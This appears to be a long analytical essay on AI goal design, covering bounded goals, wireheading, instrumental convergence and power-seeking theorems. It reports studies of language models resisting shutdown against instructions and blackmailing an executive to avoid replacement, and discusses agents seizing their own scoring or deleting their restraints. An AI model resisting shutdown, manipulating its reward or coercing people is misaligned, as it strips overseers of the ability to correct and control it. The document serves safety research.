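Byrnes objects in *Re SMTM* that the difference between maximising and minimising is irrelevant, because any agent that maximises a quantity *X* also minimises −*X* and, if *X* is positive, 1/*X*. If *X* is the number of deliveries, for example, 1/*X* is 0.01 after 100 deliveries and 0.001 after 1,000. It never reaches zero, so an agent that minimises 1/*X* has the same reason to continue as one that maximises deliveries.

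The important difference between goals is whether the agent can fully meet them. Byrnes contrasts putting three paperclips in a bin with making as much money as possible. The goals in the following table differ in this way, regardless of the verbs used to describe them.

| Goal | Can the agent fully meet it? |
| --- | --- |
| Maximise the number of deliveries | No |
| Minimise 1 divided by the number of deliveries | No |
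| Put three paperclips in a bin | Yes |
| Keep a room at 20 °C | Yes, but it has to keep acting |
| Double the number of plants every week | Yes, for a while, but each week's target is larger |

Slime Mold Time Mold can accept this correction, because their safer postal agent's error can reach zero. Their proposal then becomes one for bounded goals, which an agent can fully meet. After that point, more is either no better or worse.

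A bounded goal can still keep an agent busy indefinitely. Byrnes notes that he has eaten about 40,000 meals and still wants another. He uses this to warn against judging by human standards how much an AI will find sufficient, since an AI with a solar cell that is 23 per cent efficient might work ruthlessly to reach 23.1 per cent. A recurring need like hunger is less dangerous than that because each meal satisfies it for a while, but the agent's rest is still temporary.

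Byrnes also objects that people may try to build an agent with a bounded goal but accidentally give it an open-ended one. Slime Mold Time Mold's own argument supports him. If designers can't tell which reward a trained agent is pursuing, they may not be able to tell which set point it has learned, or whether it has one.

### Certainty can always increase

Even an agent that really has a bounded goal may find something to improve. Suppose it wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and has put them there. Someone might still steal one, or the agent might have miscounted. It can count again, guard the bin and build walls around it. Each step raises the probability that the bin holds exactly 100 paperclips, but the probability never reaches 1.

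A similar problem arises with regulators that keep a quantity steady. If a room is 1 degree too warm half the time and 1 degree too cold the other half, its average temperature is right, but its average squared error is 1. The agent can reduce that error only by making the temperature steadier, for example by sealing the windows or keeping people out.

Penalising effort can stop an agent from pursuing certainty indefinitely. Suppose there is a 1 per cent risk of losing a paperclip and each guard halves the remaining risk. The first guard reduces it by 0.5 percentage points, the second by 0.25, and the seventh by less than 0.01. If the penalty for each guard is equivalent to 0.01 percentage points of risk, the agent stops after six, whereas with no penalty it would keep adding guards forever.

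Pihlakas relies on the agent's other needs to limit wall-building. Time spent on walls is taken from needs that are further from their targets, so at some point the walls are no longer worth building. He adds that people who order 100 paperclips usually want to take them away, so an agent doesn't need to keep the number at 100 for ever.

These replies work if the downsides are large enough and the agent can't avoid them. A designer could also tell the agent that 99 per cent certainty is enough. The agent then has no reason to seek more certainty, but it also has no reason to prefer a modest plan to an extreme one if both reach 99 per cent.

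### Warehouse stock and a billion dollars

Byrnes also distinguishes two kinds of problem. In the first, a quantity has a single best level, and moving towards it always helps. His example is warehouse stock. If the best level is 500 crates, a manager with 700 should order less and one with 300 should order more. The body's sweating and shivering reflexes work similarly. A simple feedback loop can solve such a problem without planning.

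Making a billion dollars or winning at chess requires planning, creativity and the pursuit of intermediate goals. A chess player, for example, may have to give up a queen to win ten moves later, and would miss the win by always making the move that looks best immediately. Byrnes thinks we can learn little from the success of ordinary control systems about agents that can solve such problems. He also thinks people have wanted such agents since AI research began.

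This distinction is separate from the one between bounded and open-ended goals. Winning one game of chess and making exactly a billion dollars are both goals that an agent can fully meet, but both require planning, so a bounded goal doesn't guarantee modest methods.

Slime Mold Time Mold could correctly reply that people plan creatively while serving bounded needs, but this would weaken their evidence. People are much less reliable than thermostats, which are reliable partly because they can't plan. An agent that could earn a billion dollars would be closer to people than to thermostats in its ability to plan, so evidence about its safety would have to come from agents that plan.

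### Competitors without restraint

If someone builds an AI that does a reasonable amount of work and then stops, Byrnes expects somebody else to build one that keeps working, because it would earn more money and do more impressive things. The second AI might escape control, but some people will take that risk.

Competition can also create a positive feedback loop. If two investment funds start equal and one grows by 5 per cent a year while the other grows by 10, the faster one has about 72 per cent of their combined money after 20 years. If money buys more computers and better agents, the slower, restrained fund falls further behind.

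Some of the disadvantage may be avoidable. Much useful work consists of tasks that end, such as repairing a program or booking a flight. A company can give a restrained agent one task after another, with people deciding each time whether another is worthwhile. But those decisions take time, so the company still has a reason to let the agent choose its own next task. Laws or liability for damage could weaken that incentive.

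The objection shows that one developer's restraint can't protect the world from another developer's agent, but not that restrained agents are unsafe. Byrnes agrees that people will build restrained AIs, and says they already do, but he expects them to build dangerous ones too.

### An agent that removes its own restraint

A restrained agent might also give up its restraint. Many people settle for "good enough" partly because effort is unpleasant, and a designer could make effort unpleasant for an AI. Byrnes replies that such an AI might delete the code that makes it lazy, or create a copy of itself without that code. He compares this to a person who takes Adderall, a stimulant, to work harder.

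Suppose an agent gains 0.001 units of utility from the extra security of a fortress and loses 0.0001 for each hour of effort. It won't build the fortress itself, because that would take 1,000 hours and lose it 0.1. But if it can make a tireless copy of itself in 5 hours, it loses only 0.0005, and the copy can build the fortress. The agent's laziness doesn't prevent this plan, because the plan takes so little of its own effort.

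Pihlakas answers that making a copy has consequences for the original agent, because it is responsible for what the copy does. A properly built copy would also respect all of the original's needs, so it would stop building walls when they began to interfere with something else.

This is a good answer when the restraint is part of what the agent wants. An agent that wants a room at 20 degrees has no reason to create a successor that wants it at 30. A lazy agent, however, gains if someone else does the work. Pihlakas's design therefore does better than simple laziness, provided that the needs that limit the agent cover everything people care about. If no need covers the people living where the fortress will stand, neither the agent nor its copy has a reason to spare them.

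### Language models in simple balancing games

Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether language models could balance needs when told to. They used two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which newer models have since replaced. Each model played four text games, with ten trials of 100 steps per game. At every step, the model received the rules, the full record of the trial so far and a separate score for each objective, and it replied with one or two numbers.

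| Game | What good play requires | What the models did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renewable resource | Harvest steadily and leave enough to regrow | GPT-4o mini often harvested too little and repeated patterns; Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to harvest too much |
| One need | Keep a level near its target despite random changes | Both mostly succeeded |
| Two needs | Keep two independent levels near their targets | Both sometimes pushed one level far above its target |
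| Two growing totals | Divide up to 10 units a step so that both totals grow evenly | Both tended to put everything into one total |

In one resource trial, GPT-4o mini let the stock reach its maximum of 20. It could then have harvested 5 units at every step without reducing the stock, but it kept harvesting 2, 3 and 4 units in a repeating pattern.

The most extreme failure came in a trial with two needs, each with a target of 100. GPT-4o mini kept increasing the amount it added to the second level, usually by 5 units each time, until that level was nearly 11,000 above its target. It kept the first level within about 10 units of its target. In one step near the end, the model gained 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 for excess.

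In a trial with two growing totals, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its units fairly evenly at first, then put all 10 into the first total from the eleventh step on. By the end, the totals were 1,076 and 154, and the model was earning less than 1 point per step from harvesting and losing 460 for imbalance. Pihlakas and Kuriakose added a hint to the instructions saying that balance was necessary, which improved performance but did not prevent all such failures.

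The models often played well for dozens of steps before going wrong, so they seem to have understood the task. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add in a forum post that failures began at different times but then usually followed a typical course.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose say these failures resemble runaway optimisation. The resemblance is clear in the numbers, but a model that loses 460 points to gain 1 is not maximising its score. They suggest several explanations but do not test them. A model may copy the pattern of its own recent answers, so that each large number makes another more likely, which would be positive feedback without any desire for more. Training may instead have taught it to treat more as better, or to add up objectives in a way that lets one replace another.

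The experiment is also small. Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified the patterns partly by reading the records, and they do not report how often each occurred. There seem to be no published reruns on newer models, which might do much better. The results show that a model can understand a bounded goal and still fail to follow it for long, which is a problem for creating a regulator by instruction alone.

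### Learners that can reset their own needs

Bounded goals might also be expected to discourage wireheading, in which an agent manipulates its own reward or need signal instead of changing what the signal was meant to track. An agent gains little by tampering with a signal that can provide only a limited reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested this idea with agents that learned by trial and error in a simple grid world.

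In the main task, an agent had 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal earned up to 1 point, with faster solutions earning more. The agent also had three needs, which it relieved by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 0.75, and the reward from needs was the fall in drive, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory. Creating a need in order to satisfy it gains nothing under this rule, so an agent could never earn more than 0.75 in total from its needs.

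Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that set all three needs to zero. Agents with this action learned to solve the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. In a second task with a locked door, agents with the action succeeded in 0 of 20 runs and those without it in 20 of 20.

The agents would have earned more by solving the main task. An agent that failed could earn at most 0.75 in total. On each of 200 sample layouts, Metoyer found a route that used the reset once or twice, reached the goal and earned at least 1.46. The agents with the reset action earned only about 0.7.

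They also hadn't learned to press the reset button constantly. In the four settings of the main task, they used it on 6 to 27 per cent of steps, where choosing at random among the seven actions would give 14 per cent, and their choices remained almost as varied as random ones. They usually picked up the key but seldom opened the door. Nearly all had reached the goal by chance early in training, but few learned to reach it reliably.

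Metoyer suggests a reason, which the experiments did not test. An agent that acts at random for 640 steps resets its needs about 91 times, which is enough to collect most of the 0.75. It gets this relief often and rarely reaches the goal, so the frequent small rewards may obscure the fact that reaching the goal yields more reward.

In one setting, 11 of 20 runs succeeded when the agents had only the reward for reaching the goal. All 20 succeeded when the agents also had needs, but only 1 did when they could satisfy those needs directly by resetting them without penalty. Metoyer then penalized the agents for each reset.

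| Cost of each reset | Runs that solved the task, out of 20 | Median resets per episode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 38.6 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 27.1 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

A cost of 0.1 was enough to restore the task in all 20 runs, although Metoyer had predicted before the experiment that only about 3 would succeed.

These experiments used two small tasks and one learning algorithm with almost unchanged settings, and the reset was always available. A more capable learner might discover the better strategy. Still, the result shows that a cap on reward can remove an agent's incentive to abandon its task without ensuring that the agent will learn the task. The failure was harmless because the agents wandered about with their needs satisfied, but an agent that could plan might protect its reset action, including from people who tried to switch it off.

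### Addiction-like behaviour in machines

Slime Mold Time Mold's account of human addiction closely resembles wireheading. They imagine a drug that sets every error signal to zero until it wears off. A person who takes it when slightly cold learns only that it removes a small discomfort. A person who takes it when very lonely learns that it removes loneliness faster than seeing friends does, although the loneliness returns unchanged. With repeated use, the person also learns to take the drug in response to hunger, tiredness and other needs.

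This account predicts that people who take a drug when their needs are already met are less likely to become addicted, which could partly explain why some people use drugs without becoming addicted. It also counts against the safety of regulators, because an agent that learns to reduce its error signals by any means that works can do so with a false reading as well as with a real correction.

Some of Metoyer's agents behaved compulsively even without a reset action. They kept picking up the key and dropping it, because each pick-up relieved one need. No agent did this persistently when the needs grew slowly, but 18 of 20 did at one of the faster rates. Their other two needs stayed near the maximum, and they rarely reached the goal. In the second task, the behaviour appeared early in training, but almost every agent later stopped.

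Metoyer also cites Vahid Behzadan and colleagues (2018), who studied learning agents that play Snake, a video game in which a snake collects food. They worked out the conditions under which these agents develop "addictive" policies towards a drug-like reward. Their work shows that addiction-like choices can arise in a simple learner and can depend on how the designer sets the rewards.

Language models can show similar behaviour without bodily needs. Pihlakas and Kuriakose cite experiments from 2025 in which Lee and colleagues let language models play slot machines and saw behaviour resembling gambling addiction. They suggest that it may come from a tendency to continue past patterns. If so, a model could keep betting because its history is full of bets, without anything like craving. Researchers could test this by giving models the same balance and odds but different betting histories. A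 model that mainly copies its past should bet more after a history full of bets, even when that history contains no useful information about the machine.

### Satisfying an AI's cheap wants

Some AI safety researchers propose using satiation deliberately. Training may leave an AI with goals its developers never intended, and some could be easy to satisfy. For example, an AI might aim for a high score on its tasks, whether or not it has done them well. If the developers simply gave it the score, it would have less to gain by cheating or by working against them.

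The proposal depends on the AI's goal being bounded. Developers can easily give a score of 100 to an AI that aims for 100, but an AI that aims for the highest possible score will still prefer 101. Developers would have to find out which kind of goal the AI has, and the AI might have a reason to mislead them.

Metoyer's agents suggest another difficulty, because an AI that gets its score without doing the work may not learn to do it. Developers could make the score depend on good behaviour, but then the AI would gain by hiding bad behaviour. Giving the AI the score freely only after training would avoid interfering with learning, though an AI that works only for the score might still stop working. If it also cares about future scores, a high score today isn't enough. It relies on the developers to keep providing them, and could make them more certain by taking control of the scoring itself.

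## Whether goal-directed systems preserve themselves by default

An AI that took control of its own scoring would have to keep running to keep getting high scores. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues think this would give it a reason to protect itself and gather resources. They add that dangerous subgoals such as self-preservation are likely to emerge whatever goal an AI starts with.

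Several separate claims can make this seem obvious:

- Selection: most things that exist today are things that resisted destruction.
- Constitution: a living thing has to keep acting in order to exist.
- Instrument: an agent that plans for a goal has a reason to survive until it reaches it.

All of these arguments apply to a fox, which makes them easy to confuse. But a newly built machine has no ancestors for selection to have shaped, and it still exists after someone switches it off, so only the instrumental argument gives much reason to expect it to resist being switched off.

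### Selection without effort

Ashby (1962), in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, argued that selection can occur without a selector. Most states of a system are unstable, and the system leaves these but stays in the stable ones, so it moves from many possible states to a few. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* quotes his conclusion that "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection".

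One of Ashby's examples was a computer memory full of random digits. The computer takes two digits, multiplies them and replaces the first with the last digit of the product. For example, 7 and 6 give 42, so a 2 replaces the 7. If every digit meets a random partner once per round, the memory changes like this:

| Round | Odd digits | Zeros |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 25% | 27% |
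| 2 | 6% | 55% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.002% | 97% |

Odd digits disappear because a product is odd only if both numbers are odd. Zeros take over because zero times anything is zero, so they last without any mechanism to protect them.

Ashby had already applied this reasoning to life, in a 1956 passage that Inquiry Into Inquiry's *Cybernetics • Regulation In Biological Systems • Selection 1* (2019) reproduces. Some carbon compounds copy themselves, so each one makes another more likely. This positive feedback made the earth's lifeless state unstable. Two billion years of destruction then removed every form that was bad at surviving. Ashby concluded that eyes, claws and brains are all means to survival. Geologists now put the earth's age at more than twice his figure of two billion years.

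In the notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi objects that some systems never settle, since certain chaotic ones pass through nearly all their possible states. Ashby also claimed that every isolated system with unchanging laws will develop organisms adapted to their surroundings, but a memory full of zeros counts as an organism only if the word is used very loosely.

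Natural selection explains well why animals avoid death without having reasoned about it, but it predicts much less about machines. Thermostats became common because people bought them, and buyers want a thermostat they can switch off.

Selection could still favour resistance to deletion if programs ran in large numbers, even if none of them planned to resist. Suppose operators run 1,000 programs, 10 of which happen to be hard to delete, and every day they delete half of the others. After ten days, the 10 hard-to-delete programs remain, along with about one ordinary program. The outcome also depends on what people copy. If the operators copy each surviving ordinary program once a day, there are still 990 of those after ten days.

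### Jonas on machines and organisms

The philosopher Hans Jonas attacked cybernetics in a 1953 essay that he later reworked for his book *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He distinguished serving a purpose from having one. Feedback connects a target-seeking torpedo's sensor to its rudder, but the purpose belongs to whoever fired it. To have a purpose of its own, the torpedo would need some concern for the outcome.

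Jonas thought that animals' concern for their own existence comes from metabolism. An animal must constantly replace the material it is made of, or it dies. A machine such as a thermostat still exists when it isn't running.

Ashby called the kind of system he described in *Design for a Brain* "self-preserving". His homeostat kept its magnets near the centre, but it did nothing to protect its power supply, and it could sit unharmed in a cupboard with the power off. The positions of its magnets were essential variables only because Ashby chose to treat them that way.

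Jonas's line between organisms and machines isn't perfectly sharp. A dry seed or frozen embryo can almost stop metabolizing and start again later. An engineer could also build a machine that must act to keep existing, such as a drone that will be wrecked if it stops flying. Jonas could reply that the crash would not matter to the drone, but the drone could avoid crashing even if that is true.

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, agrees that an AI's ends come from outside, as a bed's purpose comes from the people who make and use it. But an imposed end still requires certain means, which Aristotle called hypothetical necessity. A saw has to be hard to cut wood, and an AI has to keep running for most of the month to finish a month's work. Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals as normal features of advanced AI, because they can't expect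 to eliminate them.

This conclusion needs another step, because a goal's requirements affect a machine's behaviour only if the machine or its designer takes them into account. A saw has to be hard in order to cut, for example, but it does nothing to obtain the iron that would make it hard.

### Taylor's objection to the 1943 definition

Whether goal-directed systems protect themselves depends on what counts as goal-directed. The philosopher Richard Taylor thought Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's definition was so broad that it fitted almost anything. They counted any change relative to the surroundings as behaviour, and Taylor pointed out in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that a motionless object therefore "behaves" whenever something moves near it.

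Taylor also thought that one could call almost any result the goal after the fact. A rock that rolls downhill and stops at a fence has reached a final condition too. He suspected that people identify the goals of lifeless things by bringing in human purposes without saying so.

In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier paper, and complained that he had offered no account of his own. Taylor then gave one, in which purposeful behaviour requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. He used "belief" broadly enough that a man whose chair collapses counts as having believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it.

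Taylor was right about the parked car, but fewer things are controlled by error than he thought. A torpedo changes course when its target turns, whereas a rolling rock does not steer around a fence. The 1943 category of teleological behaviour therefore marks a real distinction. But it includes thermostats, and a thermostat does nothing to stop someone from switching it off. Self-preservation therefore requires more than goal-directedness in the 1943 sense, and the extra requirement looks a lot like the beliefs and desires Taylor described.

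### What the instrumental argument requires

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the best-known early version of the instrumental argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He warned that even a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and take resources, unless its designers were very careful. He described such drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted" (quoted in Clark, *The Veto Variable*, 2026). In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means. Bostrom limited his claim to "many" agents and a "fairly wide range" of conditions, so it is weaker than Bengio and colleagues' claim that the original goal makes no difference.

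For the argument to work, an agent needs at least the following:

- Part of its goal lies in the future, after the moment when someone might switch it off.
- It predicts what different actions would lead to and chooses between them on that basis.
- Its predictions include itself, so that it can foresee that it will do nothing once it is off.
- It doesn't expect anyone else to reach the goal equally well without it.
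- It has some way to make shutdown less likely, and the benefit exceeds the cost.

| System | Does it look ahead? | Does it model itself? | Does it lose anything by being off? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | No | No | Nothing that it can represent |
| Ordinary chess program | Yes, many moves | No, only the board | Nothing that it can represent |
| Delivery robot that plans its charging | Yes, for hours | Yes, at least its battery | The parcels it has not delivered |

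Chess programs are a problem for Omohundro's example. They have long played better than any human, but they don't resist being turned off, because they predict only how pieces move on a board. Being good at a task is therefore not enough to make a system protect itself. His warning applies to a robot that plans in the physical world and has a model of that world that includes itself.

The delivery robot already preserves itself in a small way. It skips a parcel and returns to its charger because a flat battery would leave ten others undelivered. Its owner wants this behaviour. The worry is about an agent that would also avoid being switched off by a person, because that too would stop it from finishing its task.

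### When avoiding shutdown is worth the cost

Suppose an agent values success at 1 and is sure to succeed if it keeps running. There is a 20 per cent chance that someone will switch it off first, which would leave it with 0. It can prevent the shutdown, but must give up some value to do so.

| Choice | Expected value |
| --- | --- |
| Accept the risk | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Prevent shutdown at a cost of 0.05 | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 |
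| Prevent shutdown at a cost of 0.3 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 |

Prevention is worthwhile at a cost of 0.05 but not at 0.3. In general, it pays if

cost < chance of shutdown × (value if left on − value if switched off).

The limit here is 0.2. Clark makes a similar distinction between an incentive and a regret. An agent that can gain overall by reducing the risk has an incentive to do so, while one that can't has only a regret, in that it does worse than it might have done.

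This calculation doesn't require an open-ended goal. If success, worth 1, meant putting three paperclips in a bin, the agent would still gain 0.15 by giving up 0.05 to stay on. A bounded goal does limit how much the agent will give up, whereas an agent that expects to gain 100 units by running would give up as many as 20 to remove the same risk. The agent also loses nothing from shutdown once it has finished its goal, but a goal of holding a quantity steady is never finished.

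The calculation also shows why a weak agent's obedience is poor evidence of how a strong one would behave. Suppose that a failed attempt to resist leads to certain shutdown, but that trying has no other drawback. If an attempt has a 60 per cent chance of working, it is worth 0.6, so the agent does better to accept the original risk. At 90 per cent, the attempt is worth 0.9, so the agent resists, even though its goal has not changed.

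A kind goal doesn't necessarily remove the incentive for self-preservation either. Clark argues that an AI that cares about human welfare has a strong reason not to kill the people who can switch it off, but may still have a reason to influence them so that they never do, which need not make anyone unhappy. The argument assumes that the agent is sure of its goal and sure that being overruled would not correct a mistake. It is unclear how many real systems meet these conditions.

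### Designs that change the sum

An agent that is unsure of its own judgement may have reason to keep its off switch working. Suppose it estimates that a plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 1 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −1. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it first lets the owner stop the plan, and the owner can tell whether the plan is good, a bad plan is stopped and worth 0, so the expected value rises to 0.6. If the owner judges wrongly in a share *e* of cases, the value falls to 0.6 − *e*, so the agent gains by deferring as long as the owner is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time. An agent that becomes certain its plan is good gains nothing from being checked.

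The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a different change. His agent would prefer three paperclips to two if it would be switched off at the same time either way. But it would have no preference between two paperclips with an early shutdown and three with a late one, so it would have no reason to give up paperclips to delay its shutdown. *The Veto Variable* assumes that an agent can rank all outcomes, and Clark acknowledges that its argument therefore doesn't cover such an agent. Whether training can reliably produce and maintain these gaps in an agent's preferences is a separate problem.

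Slime Mold Time Mold's *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* proposes an agent whose goal is to be switched off permanently. The inspiration came from game-playing programs, one of which learned to die at the end of level 1 so that it couldn't lose in level 2. People would make it slightly inconvenient for the agent to switch itself off, and promise to switch it off once it had finished a task. If it escaped, it would switch itself off.

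The plan works only if the agent finds doing the task easier than ending itself, and ending itself easier than attacking people. Slime Mold Time Mold warn that in a milder version, where the agent only wants to sleep, it might kill everyone who could wake it. They think an agent that wants to die has no need to do this. But someone can restore a deleted program from a copy, so an agent that wanted to stay off might have the same motive to kill. It might also behave alarmingly to make people shut it down. Still, the proposal is a clear counterexample to the claim that every goal leads to self-preservation.

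### Joe and the mob boss

Slime Mold Time Mold also claim that instrumental convergence isn't a problem for ordinary cybernetic agents (their term for regulators), because humans, dogs, deer, mice and squid don't spend every free moment gathering power. People can plan far ahead, yet they often spend their free time watching television. An agent might seek more power if it can't otherwise correct an error, but if it already has enough, it will just correct the error.

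In *Re SMTM*, Byrnes answers with the case of Joe, an ambitious startup founder who welds robots in his garage and campaigns to repair the local playground. A mob boss makes a credible threat to murder both of Joe's young children exactly ten years from now. Joe now cares a great deal about one future date, and he starts to do what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted:

- He makes money so that he can hire security staff.
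- He befriends the police chief and local officials.
- He tries to stay alive for ten years so that he can be there on the day.
- He learns whatever might help, and practises thinking quickly.
- He avoids anything that might make him care less, including LSD and Buddhist enlightenment.

Joe has the same kind of brain as the people watching television. His goal is also bounded, since he wants two children to be alive on a particular day and does not need a third.

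The example refutes the claim that cybernetic agents are exempt, but not Slime Mold Time Mold's observation about free time. Their own explanation nearly covers Joe, who seeks power because he lacks enough to protect his children. The remaining disagreement is about how often an AI would be in Joe's position. A thermostat-like agent that can correct its errors within minutes would seldom be in that position, whereas an AI asked to run a company for ten years would be in it from the first day.

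Byrnes also explains the television example differently. He thinks most people don't aggressively seek power because they have innate social and moral drives to follow norms and fit in, whereas Slime Mold Time Mold attribute it to satisfied needs. Squid are some evidence for the second explanation, since they have few norms to follow, but they also don't plan for next year. People with comfortable lives often do plan ahead, for example by paying into a pension for forty years, which is a mild form of gathering resources. Byrnes's explanation is more worrying for AI, because a designer would have to supply the social drives as well as the bounded needs.

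### The power-seeking theorems

Joe is a single case, but Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues tried to show in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) how common such behaviour would be across all possible goals. They represented a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the world, and counted how many reward functions make it best to keep options open.

For example, suppose an agent can end up in one of four states. One is being off, and it can reach the other three only by staying on. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these states in 24 different ways. Being off gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the best plan is to avoid shutdown. If staying on leads to 99 possible end states instead of three, avoiding shutdown is best in 99 per cent of the possible assignments.

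The count relies on a symmetry. Swapping the off state with any other state turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on, and more swaps work in this direction than in reverse. In the theorem, "power" means having many options, and "most" refers to the reward functions that these swaps produce, not to the agents that people will build.

The result about shutdown also requires an agent that has an accurate model of its world, always finds the best plan and gives weight to distant rewards. The last condition makes a large difference. Suppose the agent receives the reward for being off immediately but takes time to reach the other end states, and it values a delayed reward at only 40 per cent of its full value. The best delayed reward, 4, is then worth 1.6, so the agent avoids shutdown only when the reward for being off is 1. This happens in a quarter of the possible orders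 of the rewards, instead of three quarters.

Clark describes two attempts to relax these assumptions. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the result to many agents that don't choose perfectly, as long as changing a setting can redirect them towards different goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argued that agents that have learned a goal that fits their training are likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument assumes that training gives the agent a goal, which is disputed. Turner later warned against using his theorem to predict how trained networks will behave.

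### Gallow, Thorstad and Sharadin

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's thesis by imagining an agent with randomly chosen desires. He found that such an agent would tend to preserve its desires, leave less to chance and make choices that give it more choices later. He did not find that it would tend to preserve itself, and concluded that we shouldn't think it more likely than not to promote its own survival. An agent with random desires may like a world without itself as much as one in which it exists.

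When survival brings more choices later, as it often does, Gallow's own findings may favour it indirectly. Clark replies that the incentive to survive doesn't depend on random goals. A particular agent with a particular unfinished job loses something by being switched off, as in the calculation above. This seems right, and people usually give AI systems jobs that require them to be running. But Clark concedes that the argument gives only the direction of the incentive. Without knowing its size, one can't predict what the agent will do.

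In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), David Thorstad argues that a prediction of catastrophe requires agents to pursue power so far that people lose control of their future, not just to find some power useful. Giving up 0.05 to avoid a 20 per cent risk falls far short of that. Thorstad also doubts that results about most possible goals apply to the goals that developers actually train for.

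Developers can deliberately choose one of the rare reward functions that favour shutdown. If they can accurately give a system the goal they choose, the rarity of such functions hardly matters. If they can't, it matters more, though training errors don't pick goals evenly at random either.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) asks what it means for an action to promote a goal. One answer is that the action makes success more likely than it would otherwise be. Sharadin argues that neither this account nor its main rival supports the frightening conclusions people draw from instrumental convergence.

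Whether a goal gives a system reason to preserve itself depends on what would otherwise happen. Suppose an AI has an 80 per cent chance of curing a disease and its developers want to replace it with a new version that has a 90 per cent chance. Resisting replacement would make a cure less likely, so an AI whose only goal is the cure should accept replacement. Sharadin's objection is strong against sweeping claims about what almost any goal requires, but weaker against a claim about one agent in one situation, where the alternatives are specific enough to compare.

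### Tests with language models

Since 2025, researchers have been able to look for this behaviour in working systems. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave language models a series of simple maths problems on a computer the models could control. Partway through, the models received a notice that the computer would shut down, leaving the remaining problems unsolved. The researchers recorded whether each model allowed the shutdown or interfered with it.

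In the first tests, the researchers instructed each model to allow the shutdown. Three of OpenAI's models interfered anyway: codex-mini in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. Interference was much more common without this instruction. The researchers later ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models differed greatly, and under certain wordings some interfered in as many as 97 per cent of trials despite explicit instructions not to.

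Models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. One would expect the opposite, because developers generally train models to give the system prompt priority.

In 2026 Palisade reported a test in which Grok 4 controlled a robot dog on patrol and a person pressed a shutdown button in view of the dog's camera. The model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Ten trials are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that the behaviour can also occur outside text exercises.

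Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that Palisade's original instructions were ambiguous, because they told the model to solve all the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from doing so. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing, the models they tested stopped interfering. They concluded that the models had been trying to complete the task and had no drive to survive.

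This is good evidence against a drive to survive in those models, and it shows that clear instructions can make a large difference. But it is not evidence against the instrumental argument, which predicts that an agent will avoid shutdown in order to finish a task, even if, like Omohundro's chess robot, it places no value on survival itself. The result suggests that the models' tendency to pursue the task was weak enough for one sentence to override it. The later 97 per cent figure shows that the behaviour was harder to correct with some models and wordings.

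The models may also have lacked the self-model that the instrumental argument requires. A program that has learned to get past error messages and missing files might treat a shutdown notice as another obstacle, without representing that the program being shut down is itself.

### Separating survival from the task

Palisade found that models interfered more when the notice said they would never run again. This is harder to explain by the task alone, because running again later makes no difference to solving today's maths problems. The models might instead be repeating a pattern from human writing, in which characters who face permanent death usually fight it. Bengio and colleagues consider this a danger in its own right, since a very capable system that imitates people could pick up an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation. Selection would then matter after all, because machines would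 acquire through text an instinct that evolution gave people.

Experimenters can separate a wish to finish from a wish to continue by changing what the shutdown threatens.

| Change to the experiment | A model that wants only to finish | A model that wants only to continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It has already solved every problem | Allows shutdown | Resists |
| Another model will finish equally well | Allows shutdown | Resists |
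| The notice threatens a different computer, which holds the problems | Resists | Allows shutdown |

In a 2025 study, Anthropic ran a test close to the one in the middle row on sixteen models, each managing email for an invented company. Each model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. Instructions not to do such things reduced the rate but did not eliminate it. Some models still blackmailed him when they read that the replacement would pursue the same goal, which a model pursuing only that goal should not do.

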